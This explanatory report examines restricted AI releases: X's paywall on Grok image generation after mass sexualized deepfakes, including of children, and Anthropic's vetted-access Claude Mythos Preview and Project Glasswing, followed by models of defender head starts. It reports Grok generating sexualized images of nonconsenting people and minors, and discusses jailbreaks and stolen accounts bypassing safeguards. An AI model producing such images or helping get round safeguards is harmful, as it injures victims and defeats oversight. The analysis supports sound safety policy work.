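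If the total number of pictures fell to 22 percent of its earlier level and the share showing minimal clothing fell from 53 to 10 percent, the number of pictures showing minimal clothing fell by about 96 percent. The paywall alone would account for a 78 percent fall, and the rest would come from safeguards or fading interest. These figures cover only Grok's public account. Nobody has published a count of what people made with the free website and app over the same weeks.

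Neither change removed existing pictures. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X on January 15.

### Who a paywall stops

In a hypothetical example, a service has 100,000 users who send 1,000 abusive requests a day. The 2 percent of users who pay send 30 percent of those requests, so a paywall would stop at most the other 70 percent, or 700 a day.

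It removes less if some of the excluded people subscribe or find a free way around it. Let *s* be the share of abuse that comes from people who already pay. Of the remaining abuse, let *c* be the share from people who now subscribe and *d* the share that moves to a free route. The paywall removes

**(1 − s) × (1 − c − d)**

of the abuse. If a tenth of the excluded abuse comes back through new subscriptions and four tenths moves to a free website, only 35 percent of the original total disappears. Leaving the website open can therefore matter more than the price. (Abuse that moves to a private website may do less damage than abuse in public, so the two are not quite equivalent.)

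A monthly fee also deters occasional users before heavy users, who are the more important ones to stop. Someone who wants one picture for a joke has to pay $8 for it, while someone who makes a thousand pays less than a cent each. The people who remained on Grok fit this pattern. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. Most had only one case, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of the total, and the nine most active for 20 percent. A price per image, or a low daily limit, would constrain these nine more than a subscription does.

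The best argument for the paywall is that it helps the company identify its users. xAI presented it as extra protection against abuse by anonymous users. CIR, although critical of xAI, agrees that subscribers are easier to trace and that banned users have more trouble returning if every new account needs billing details. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, was more skeptical. He told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. X also accepts cryptocurrency, though CIR thinks that having to pay this way would still put off many casual users.

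Payment details are useful only if the company acts on them. If X had closed each account after its first case confirmed by Fontana and colleagues, 687 (45 percent) of the 1,526 cases would not have happened. In practice, X would have missed some first cases and taken time to review others. But repeat users contributed a substantial share of cases throughout the five weeks, so enforcement was patchy at best. The paywall also added no deterrent for existing subscribers, because X already had their payment details.

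### The charge that xAI was selling abuse

A spokesperson for the British prime minister, quoted by Nolan, said that the paywall merely turned a tool for producing unlawful pictures into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, called it a "money grab". Users had made explicit fakes of her, including some that she said showed her as a minor, and she told Nolan that many of those users were already verified. Lawfare drew a contrast with Google, which switched off Gemini's image generator after it produced historically absurd pictures of Nazis and kept it off until it was fixed.

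The critics are right that charging for the tool gives the company a reason to be slow about bans. If 10,000 people subscribed to keep using it, they would bring in $80,000 a month, and the company would lose part of that with every account it closed. Switching the tool off, as Google did, would have ended both the abuse and the income.

It is less clear that X introduced the paywall to make money. There are no public figures on how many people subscribed for the images, and restricting a feature that millions were using could only reduce engagement. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had boasted in early January that engagement was the highest in the company's history. Five days after introducing the paywall, X applied its technical measures to subscribers as well, which made a subscription less attractive to anyone who wanted the images. By then, however, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked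 Grok and Britain had opened an investigation, so X may have been responding to that pressure. The paywall looks more like a quick way to reduce the volume of images while keeping the feature than a plan to profit from abuse.

### An image tool inside a social network

Free tools for undressing people in photos existed long before Grok, some of them built on open image models. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo of the target, making the fake in private and posting it somewhere. X reduced these to one step and added an audience, since the photo was already there and Grok published the result as a reply that the victim and everyone else could see.

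The numbers suggest how much this mattered. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, looked at 24 hours of posts from Grok's account in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. Five other leading sites for such material averaged 79. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. (A video takes more work than a picture, so that comparison flatters the forum.)

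People also learned how to do it from the public replies, which showed them what to type and what it produced, much as ChatGPT's early users learned from each other's screenshots. More than half of the abusive requests that CIR collected in one hour on January 7 used similar or repeated wording. CIR had searched by keyword, which exaggerates the repetition, but the finding still suggests that a simple filter on common phrases could have stopped much of the abuse in its first days.

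Such a filter would not have been enough for long. In the later study, many users reached a sexualized picture through small edits, changing an outfit, then a pose, then the fabric. Each request could look harmless on its own. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards have to evaluate the whole conversation, including the pictures.

The paywall restricted who could request images, but everyone on X could still see the images subscribers made. Sending results privately to the person who asked would have removed much of the humiliation without making the model less capable. It would also have hidden the abuse from the researchers who were counting it. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, but there is no estimate of how often.

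### What regulators have done

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its investigation on January 12. It can fine X up to 10 percent of the company's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is more. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified users see pornography.

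Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers Grok where it is part of a social network, but not the standalone service when it makes an illegal image in a private exchange. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the European Union's Digital Services Act. These two laws therefore did not cover the website and app that xAI left free in January.

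The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in early 2026 and had not reached a decision by December 3. X must assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of its three reports so far had assessed Grok. An EU ban on tools for undressing people took effect in the week of December 3. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the old ones, and the Commission's delay of more than ten months in such a flagrant case supports that view.

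In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). New Mexico later sued as well and named Musk personally (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now houses the AI business, replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. This account fits poorly with AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests had worked. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

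Blocking was quicker, with Indonesia and Malaysia cutting off access to Grok within days of the paywall. X announced its technical measures that same week. As with Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, a hosted service could change quickly once it risked losing a country's users. But the change was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

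### Prices and invitations elsewhere

Most companies charge for AI to cover their costs, and any effect on misuse is a by-product. For example, ChatGPT users had to subscribe to use GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Such a fee does little to deter fraudsters, who expect to earn it back.

Many people are willing to pay even for sexual images. Fontana and colleagues cite studies of 20 "nudify" websites and 29 undressing apps that made money from their users, and of a forum where members paid for custom fakes. Charging for Grok would therefore have sent some users to other paid services rather than stopping them.

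Invitations limit how many people can use a system, regardless of their ability to pay. OpenAI used them for DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for its video generator Sora 2. During DALL-E 2's preview, reviewers confirmed at most about 15 violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The rate for Grok's subscribers in early 2026 was about 3,000 per 100,000 image conversations, some 200 times as high. The two figures measure different things, but that difference is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Invitations probably explain only a small part of it, since DALL-E 2 had several other safeguards. No published study seems to isolate the effect of invitations, or of paid tiers for stronger models, on misuse.

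About 97 percent of the image conversations in the 2026 sample were not confirmed as abuse, so a paywall aimed at the other 3 percent mostly excludes people who were not abusing the tools. It is also harder on poorer users, since a fee of $8 a month is 0.2 percent of income for someone who earns $4,000 a month and 4 percent for someone who earns $200. This hardly matters for joke pictures, but it matters more when the paid model gives better medical or legal information, because people who cannot afford the model often cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer either.

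Invitations are biased too, toward people who hear about a product early or know somebody at the company. A company could reduce both problems by verifying identity without charging, or by waiving the fee for schools and researchers. Identity checks would give X the traceability it wanted from the paywall without the income that made critics suspicious, but people would have to give their documents to a company that many of them had little reason to trust.

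## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to organizations it had picked itself. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic wanted companies to fix their programs before attackers had a similar model.

OpenAI also withheld its model when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, but its partners mostly studied that model's risks. Anthropic's partners were supposed to use Mythos Preview as a tool, so the restriction could do much good only if they found and fixed serious flaws and got the fixes to users before attackers had a comparable model.

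### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Large programs nearly always contain mistakes, and some of these let an attacker crash a computer, steal data from it or take control of it. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability and a working method of attacking it an exploit. Many vulnerabilities stay hidden for years because few people have the skill to find them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching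 it.

The model's skill at writing exploits was an even bigger change. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes a test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. With such a model, experienced attackers would succeed more often, and people who could not write an exploit themselves could start trying.

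Anthropic said it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block these uses. It planned to test them first on a weaker Claude model, where a failure would do less damage.

### The charge of publicity

Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, as critics had said about GPT-2. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

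Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that such announcements are a great way to "build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified. He traced the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the core of Linux, saying that AI-written security reports had gone from obviously wrong to real within about a month. But Kroah-Hartman was talking about AI in general, which fits Schneier's view that Mythos was not unique.

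Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The company also conceded that many public models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. Mythos's lead over its rivals was therefore probably smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them, and exploits were the main reason to fear a public release.

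The best-known result came from Mozilla, which announced that one new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. But SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the official notes for the new version listed just over 40 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities) and credited only three to Claude, so many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found all of them, but a browser maker cannot easily hire enough elite researchers to find 271 flaws for a single release.

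Schneier also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The company partly addressed this with a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure. The ledger makes old findings hard to rewrite, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the thousands of reports that are still secret are correct or important.

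### The members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing and launched it with eleven partners: three large cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

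Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to two security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements, and estimates that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that the company did not name the new members or their countries.

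### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release. Companies mostly repair their own products without publishing a count, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the vulnerabilities remain.

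Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. When a model finds a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. Anthropic or the firm then reports it to the project's maintainers, who write and release a fix. Anthropic sends some findings without the outside check, often because the maintainers ask for everything at once.

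| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share of reports fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6 percent |
| September 8 | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 18 percent |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12 percent |

The May counts of reports and fixes come from a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026), and the September counts come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November row comes from Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

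Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, produced a much lower count, which received more attention. He found only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger and another 4,866 that were with maintainers, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By his count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them.

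Both numbers come from Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November. The dashboard shows 208 more for the same period.

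VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. There is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern in Garrity's September analysis, which found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it is not a disinterested critic, but its counts are accurate.)

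Maintainers did not patch flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. From May 22 to November 2, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23, so the number of unfixed reports roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. At 23 a week, clearing them would take almost four years even if no more arrived. This estimate is pessimistic because many reports were only weeks old and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

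### Why fixing was slow

In the September ledger, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The 94.2 percent also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers did not think worth fixing.

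Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. One project is a small sample, but it shows that a report can take up a volunteer's time without making anyone safer. In October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

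Companies could fix vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of a separate product, which used a public Claude model to search their code, had fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers. Some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

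AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI could repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates and often closed only some of the routes. Simpler flaws are probably easier to repair, but a maintainer still has to check each fix.

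Reporting a vulnerability can put users at risk if the fix is slow. By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The deadline encourages companies to act, but an overloaded volunteer who maintains software may miss it, and attackers can then read about a flaw they can still exploit. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack people who have not updated. Models like Mythos make this comparison faster.

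In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Part of its response was a service that offers important open-source projects free scans (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that join get the findings immediately, without a human checking them first. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by moving the checking to maintainers, so Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports.

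### Attacks since April

VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November 9 and found that attackers had exploited two of them. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year. Recorded vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing from year to year.

There was no visible wave of attacks, but this does not show that Glasswing prevented one. As with GPT-2, people would see little misuse whether the restriction had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. The 442 flaws are a poor test of the danger because defenders heard about them first. A better test would be what attackers do once they have a comparable model without safeguards, but few if any attackers had one in the first half of 2026. Counts of exploited flaws also miss undetected attacks, for which a secret vulnerability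 is most useful.

### Leaks and rival models

A restricted release is only as secure as the people given access. If each member of Glasswing independently had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200. Expanding the program protected more software but also gave intruders more ways to gain access.

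An article by the blog Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) mentioned a breach investigation involving Glasswing, but it gave too little detail to establish that anybody reached Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic takes the risk of stolen accounts seriously. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) reports that users in the basic tier of its newer program have until December 15 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which work like passwords and are easy to steal. Anthropic can also close a stolen account, because members have only hosted access.

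Competition was a more certain limit on the head start. Around April 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model for selected defenders, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). This was about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, though it does not show that OpenAI's model was as good as Anthropic's. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

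By November, OpenAI seems to have caught up with the original Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists cybersecurity test scores of 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 (a successor to Mythos Preview), and 76.3 percent for the newest version. The comparison is rough because the two laboratories' scores come from different tasks.

The head start ends when somebody offers a comparable model without safeguards, most likely by publishing the weights. A rival that also vets its users does not end it. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, the head start could end by the spring of 2027. It was probably never going to last much more than a year, and by November 2026 most of the reported flaws in open-source software were still unfixed.

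### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had better safeguards. On June 2, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. But two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were already in use in mid-June, when a US government order made the company temporarily withdraw both. The safeguards may have been almost ready on June 2, or Anthropic may have accepted a lower standard than its statement implied.

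Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Both are the same underlying model, but they have different safeguards. The public can buy Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can get Mythos, which has fewer blocks. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

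For most purposes, the public loses little by using Fable instead of Mythos. Fable scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3 percent, a difference Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The public loses more in security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce how often they block people who are only writing secure code. A small company that wants to test its own website may therefore find the public model unhelpful.

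The arrangement also leaves the safeguards as the only barrier between an attacker and the dangerous abilities. In April, an attacker needed a stolen account to send requests to Mythos Preview. With Fable, anyone can send requests to the same model that vetted users have. A universal jailbreak of the kind Clymer and colleagues simulated would give the public roughly what Mythos users get until Anthropic fixed it. In return, millions of people can use the model's other abilities, which the April restriction had also withheld.

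Safeguards now matter more than a model's place in Anthropic's range, because restricting the strongest model is not enough if an ordinary one surpasses it a few months later. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6 percent on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for vetting security professionals and created three tiers. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. Defense Access is for work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access is for testing systems by attacking them and is open only to organizations. Glasswing's existing members moved to the third tier, Specialized Access.

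Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. This matters because even a vetted company can have a dishonest employee. But a security firm's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems, and those records would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which the data stays on the customer's systems and software checks it there for misuse.

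OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users a different set of safeguards. In June it also announced Project Daybreak, its own effort to repair software with partners. Both companies thus reserve certain models or settings for people who can show that they defend systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to limit vetted access to friendly researchers. Mierczuk and colleagues, of the password company 1Password, used both companies' programs for their unflattering study of AI-written fixes. People had earlier worried that GPT-2's partners might soften their results to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so this is a good sign, though one study cannot show that critics won't lose access.

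### Choosing who goes first

All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and nearly all are large companies. They got early access to a powerful model, with credits to pay for it, while smaller competitors waited. Tech Jacks Solutions told security managers at mid-sized companies that they were "not in the room", and asked who would govern a coalition whose members compete with each other.

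The best reply is that a repair to Windows, an iPhone or the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it. Tech Jacks Solutions also said that the same managers would almost certainly receive fixes from the project. If Anthropic could admit only 50 organizations without losing control of the model, it made sense to start with those whose code the most people use. The reply is weaker for software that a hospital or a local bank has written for itself, because no launch partner will search it.

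The number of users is not the only thing that matters, however. A rough measure of the benefit of admitting an organization is

**people protected × increase in the share of flaws fixed**

Suppose a large company and a two-person project each write code that 100 million people use. With the new model, the company, which already has a security team, would raise the share of flaws it fixes from 80 to 85 percent. The project would go from 20 to 60 percent if it got the model and money for staff. Giving the project both would do eight times as much good as giving the company the model. But if the project got only a longer list of flaws, without money for staff, the share it fixed might hardly change.

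Glasswing's budget fits this analysis poorly. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, although open-source projects most lacked money to pay people. Divided evenly among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, the $4 million in donations would come to less than $6,000 each. Anthropic did let maintainers apply for access, and it later partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help them sort through reports. Its free scans also help projects that have time to use them. The smallest projects mostly do not have that time, so the complaint that Glasswing left them out is fair, even though they received plenty of findings.

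Anthropic also decides who gets access. The blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) approves of the tiers but notes that they give the company a lot of discretion over what counts as responsible security research. A company with that discretion could favor its own customers or turn away a rival. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done so, and its first partners included Google, a direct competitor. But outsiders cannot check for subtler favoritism without knowing who applied, and Anthropic did not name the organizations it added in June.

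In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this work. Setting up such a body would have taken months and used up part of the head start, so Anthropic had a good reason to choose the first participants itself. That reason was weaker by October, when the company opened a permanent program and still handled the applications. Anthropic could publish how many applicants it rejects and why, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company, without telling attackers anything useful.

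## Two mathematical models of a head start for defenders

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a model that attackers lacked, but it did not settle how long such an advantage should last. If a developer releases a model to everyone too soon, attackers can use it to exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. If the developer waits too long, other people go without a useful tool, and attackers may get a similar one anyway.

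Two papers from 2026 model this trade-off mathematically. Their conclusions differ, largely because one assumes that attackers have to wait for the developer and the other does not. Both draw on an older theory about when to publish software flaws.

### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who acts for the public and a vendor, the company that makes the software. The planner decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Vendors typically take longer than is best for society because their customers bear much of the damage from attacks, but the threat of publication makes them release patches sooner.

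Suppose a vendor can write a patch in 45 days if it rushes, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of finding the flaw themselves. If the researcher who found the flaw publishes it at once, attackers know about it for all 45 days. If nobody ever publishes it, the vendor may take 300 days, and attackers will know about the flaw for an average of about 41 days before the patch. With a 90-day deadline that the vendor just meets, the average is about 4 days. A deadline can therefore be better than both instant publication and secrecy.

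A longer deadline does not always lead to a better outcome, or even to a better patch. Arora and colleagues also found that the planner should shorten the deadline if some users can protect themselves without a patch, although a shorter deadline can leave the other users worse off.

Such a deadline works only if the vendor can patch the flaw before attackers discover it, and users can install the patch before attackers use it to locate the flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI undermines both conditions. Attackers can now search for flaws with little effort, and they can turn a patch into an exploit in hours, which used to take days or weeks.

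Landolt and colleagues build on a game between vendors, users and a hacker in Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In that game, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Landolt and colleagues reason that AI is making the search almost effortless, so attackers will find flaws whether or not anyone publishes them. Keeping a flaw secret then protects nobody for long, but defenders can still benefit from having a better AI model than the attackers.

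### A race between patches and exploits

In Landolt and colleagues' model, a developer has a new AI system and chooses a window of *W* weeks. Defenders get the new system immediately, while attackers keep using the previous one until the window ends. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also withhold the new system from both sides.

A defender and an attacker then race over one or more flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11 percent of users then install the patch each week, so everyone has it after nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a shipped patch. Once the exploit is ready, the attacker can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of users without the patch.

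The AI model each side has determines its chance of completing a step in a given week. A step with a weekly chance *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

**1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + …**

With Mythos Preview, the attacker has an estimated 31 percent chance per week of finding the flaw and then a 26 percent chance per week of writing an exploit, so an attack takes about 7.1 weeks on average. The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, followed by a 31 percent chance per week of writing a patch and a 37 percent chance per week of testing it successfully. Including a week for shipping, the defender takes about 10.2 weeks on average. The table gives the same calculation for all five models in the paper, leaving out exploits that attackers build from patches.

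| Model | Weeks until the attacker is ready | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

When both sides always had the same model, better models led to more attacks. The attack frequency rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's total loss fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides get better models but the defender ends up little better off.

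They attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps. But in the table, the defender ships first with the two oldest models, despite having more steps. The attacker pulls ahead because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch only roughly triple. The result therefore also depends on correct estimates of which skills improved fastest.

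If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch comes before the attack. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks on average, about a week and a half longer than the defender needs to ship a patch. If each side took exactly its average time, rounded to whole weeks, an attacker with Mythos Preview would start three weeks before the patch and do 8 units of damage before everyone had installed it. An attacker with Opus 4.6 would start two weeks after the patch and do about 3 units.

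### Where the 168 days come from

The developer chooses the window by weighing the defender's benefit against a penalty for keeping the model from everyone else, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05 units a week. In a race over two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this window reduced the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's loss by 3.48 units.

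Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 throughout reduced the loss by 3.75 units, so extending the window by another 24 weeks would have gained at most 0.27 units and lost 1.2. Withholding the model from both sides was worse than the window because the defender couldn't benefit from it either.

The general argument for a window is stronger than the figure of 168 days. No public data show how much harm delay does, so the researchers tried a range of values and chose one that made a medium-length window the best. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was only 84 days. The paper covers at most three flaws at a time because the calculations grow too large with more, whereas Glasswing's members found thousands.

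Landolt and colleagues did not measure the weekly chances either, but had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read test results for the models and estimated the chance of completing each step in a week. To see how much errors in these estimates might matter, the researchers drew 150 random sets of chances around the personas' averages for each new model. A defender-first window was best in 95 percent of the draws for Mythos Preview and in at least 80 percent for the other models.

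This test is weaker than it looks. The random draws were based on how much the five personas disagreed, but all five were the same language model and could share the same mistake.

Other simplifications affect the result in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The attacker has no expenses and wants only to do damage, so it attacks more often than a real attacker would. Most importantly, during the window the attacker cannot steal the new model, trick a rival's model into helping or download a comparable one.

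The defender's loss was most sensitive to the chances of writing and testing a patch, so helping defenders with this work may do more good than giving them a few extra weeks.

### When attackers have other routes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers have to wait for the developer to open the model to everyone. Skilled attackers might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, build their own model or use a foreign one. Defenders get a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer opens the model to everyone.

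Let *m* be the deployment rate, so that defenders take 1/*m* years on average to turn access to the model into working protection. Let *s* be the attackers' substitution rate, so that they take 1/*s* years on average to get a comparable model, and let *t* be the length of the window in years. Commey assumes that both rates are constant. The chance density that defenders finish at time *x* is then *m*e^(−*mx*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−*sx*). Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives the chance that defenders deploy in time:

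**∫₀ᵗ m e^(−mx) e^(−sx) dx = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))**

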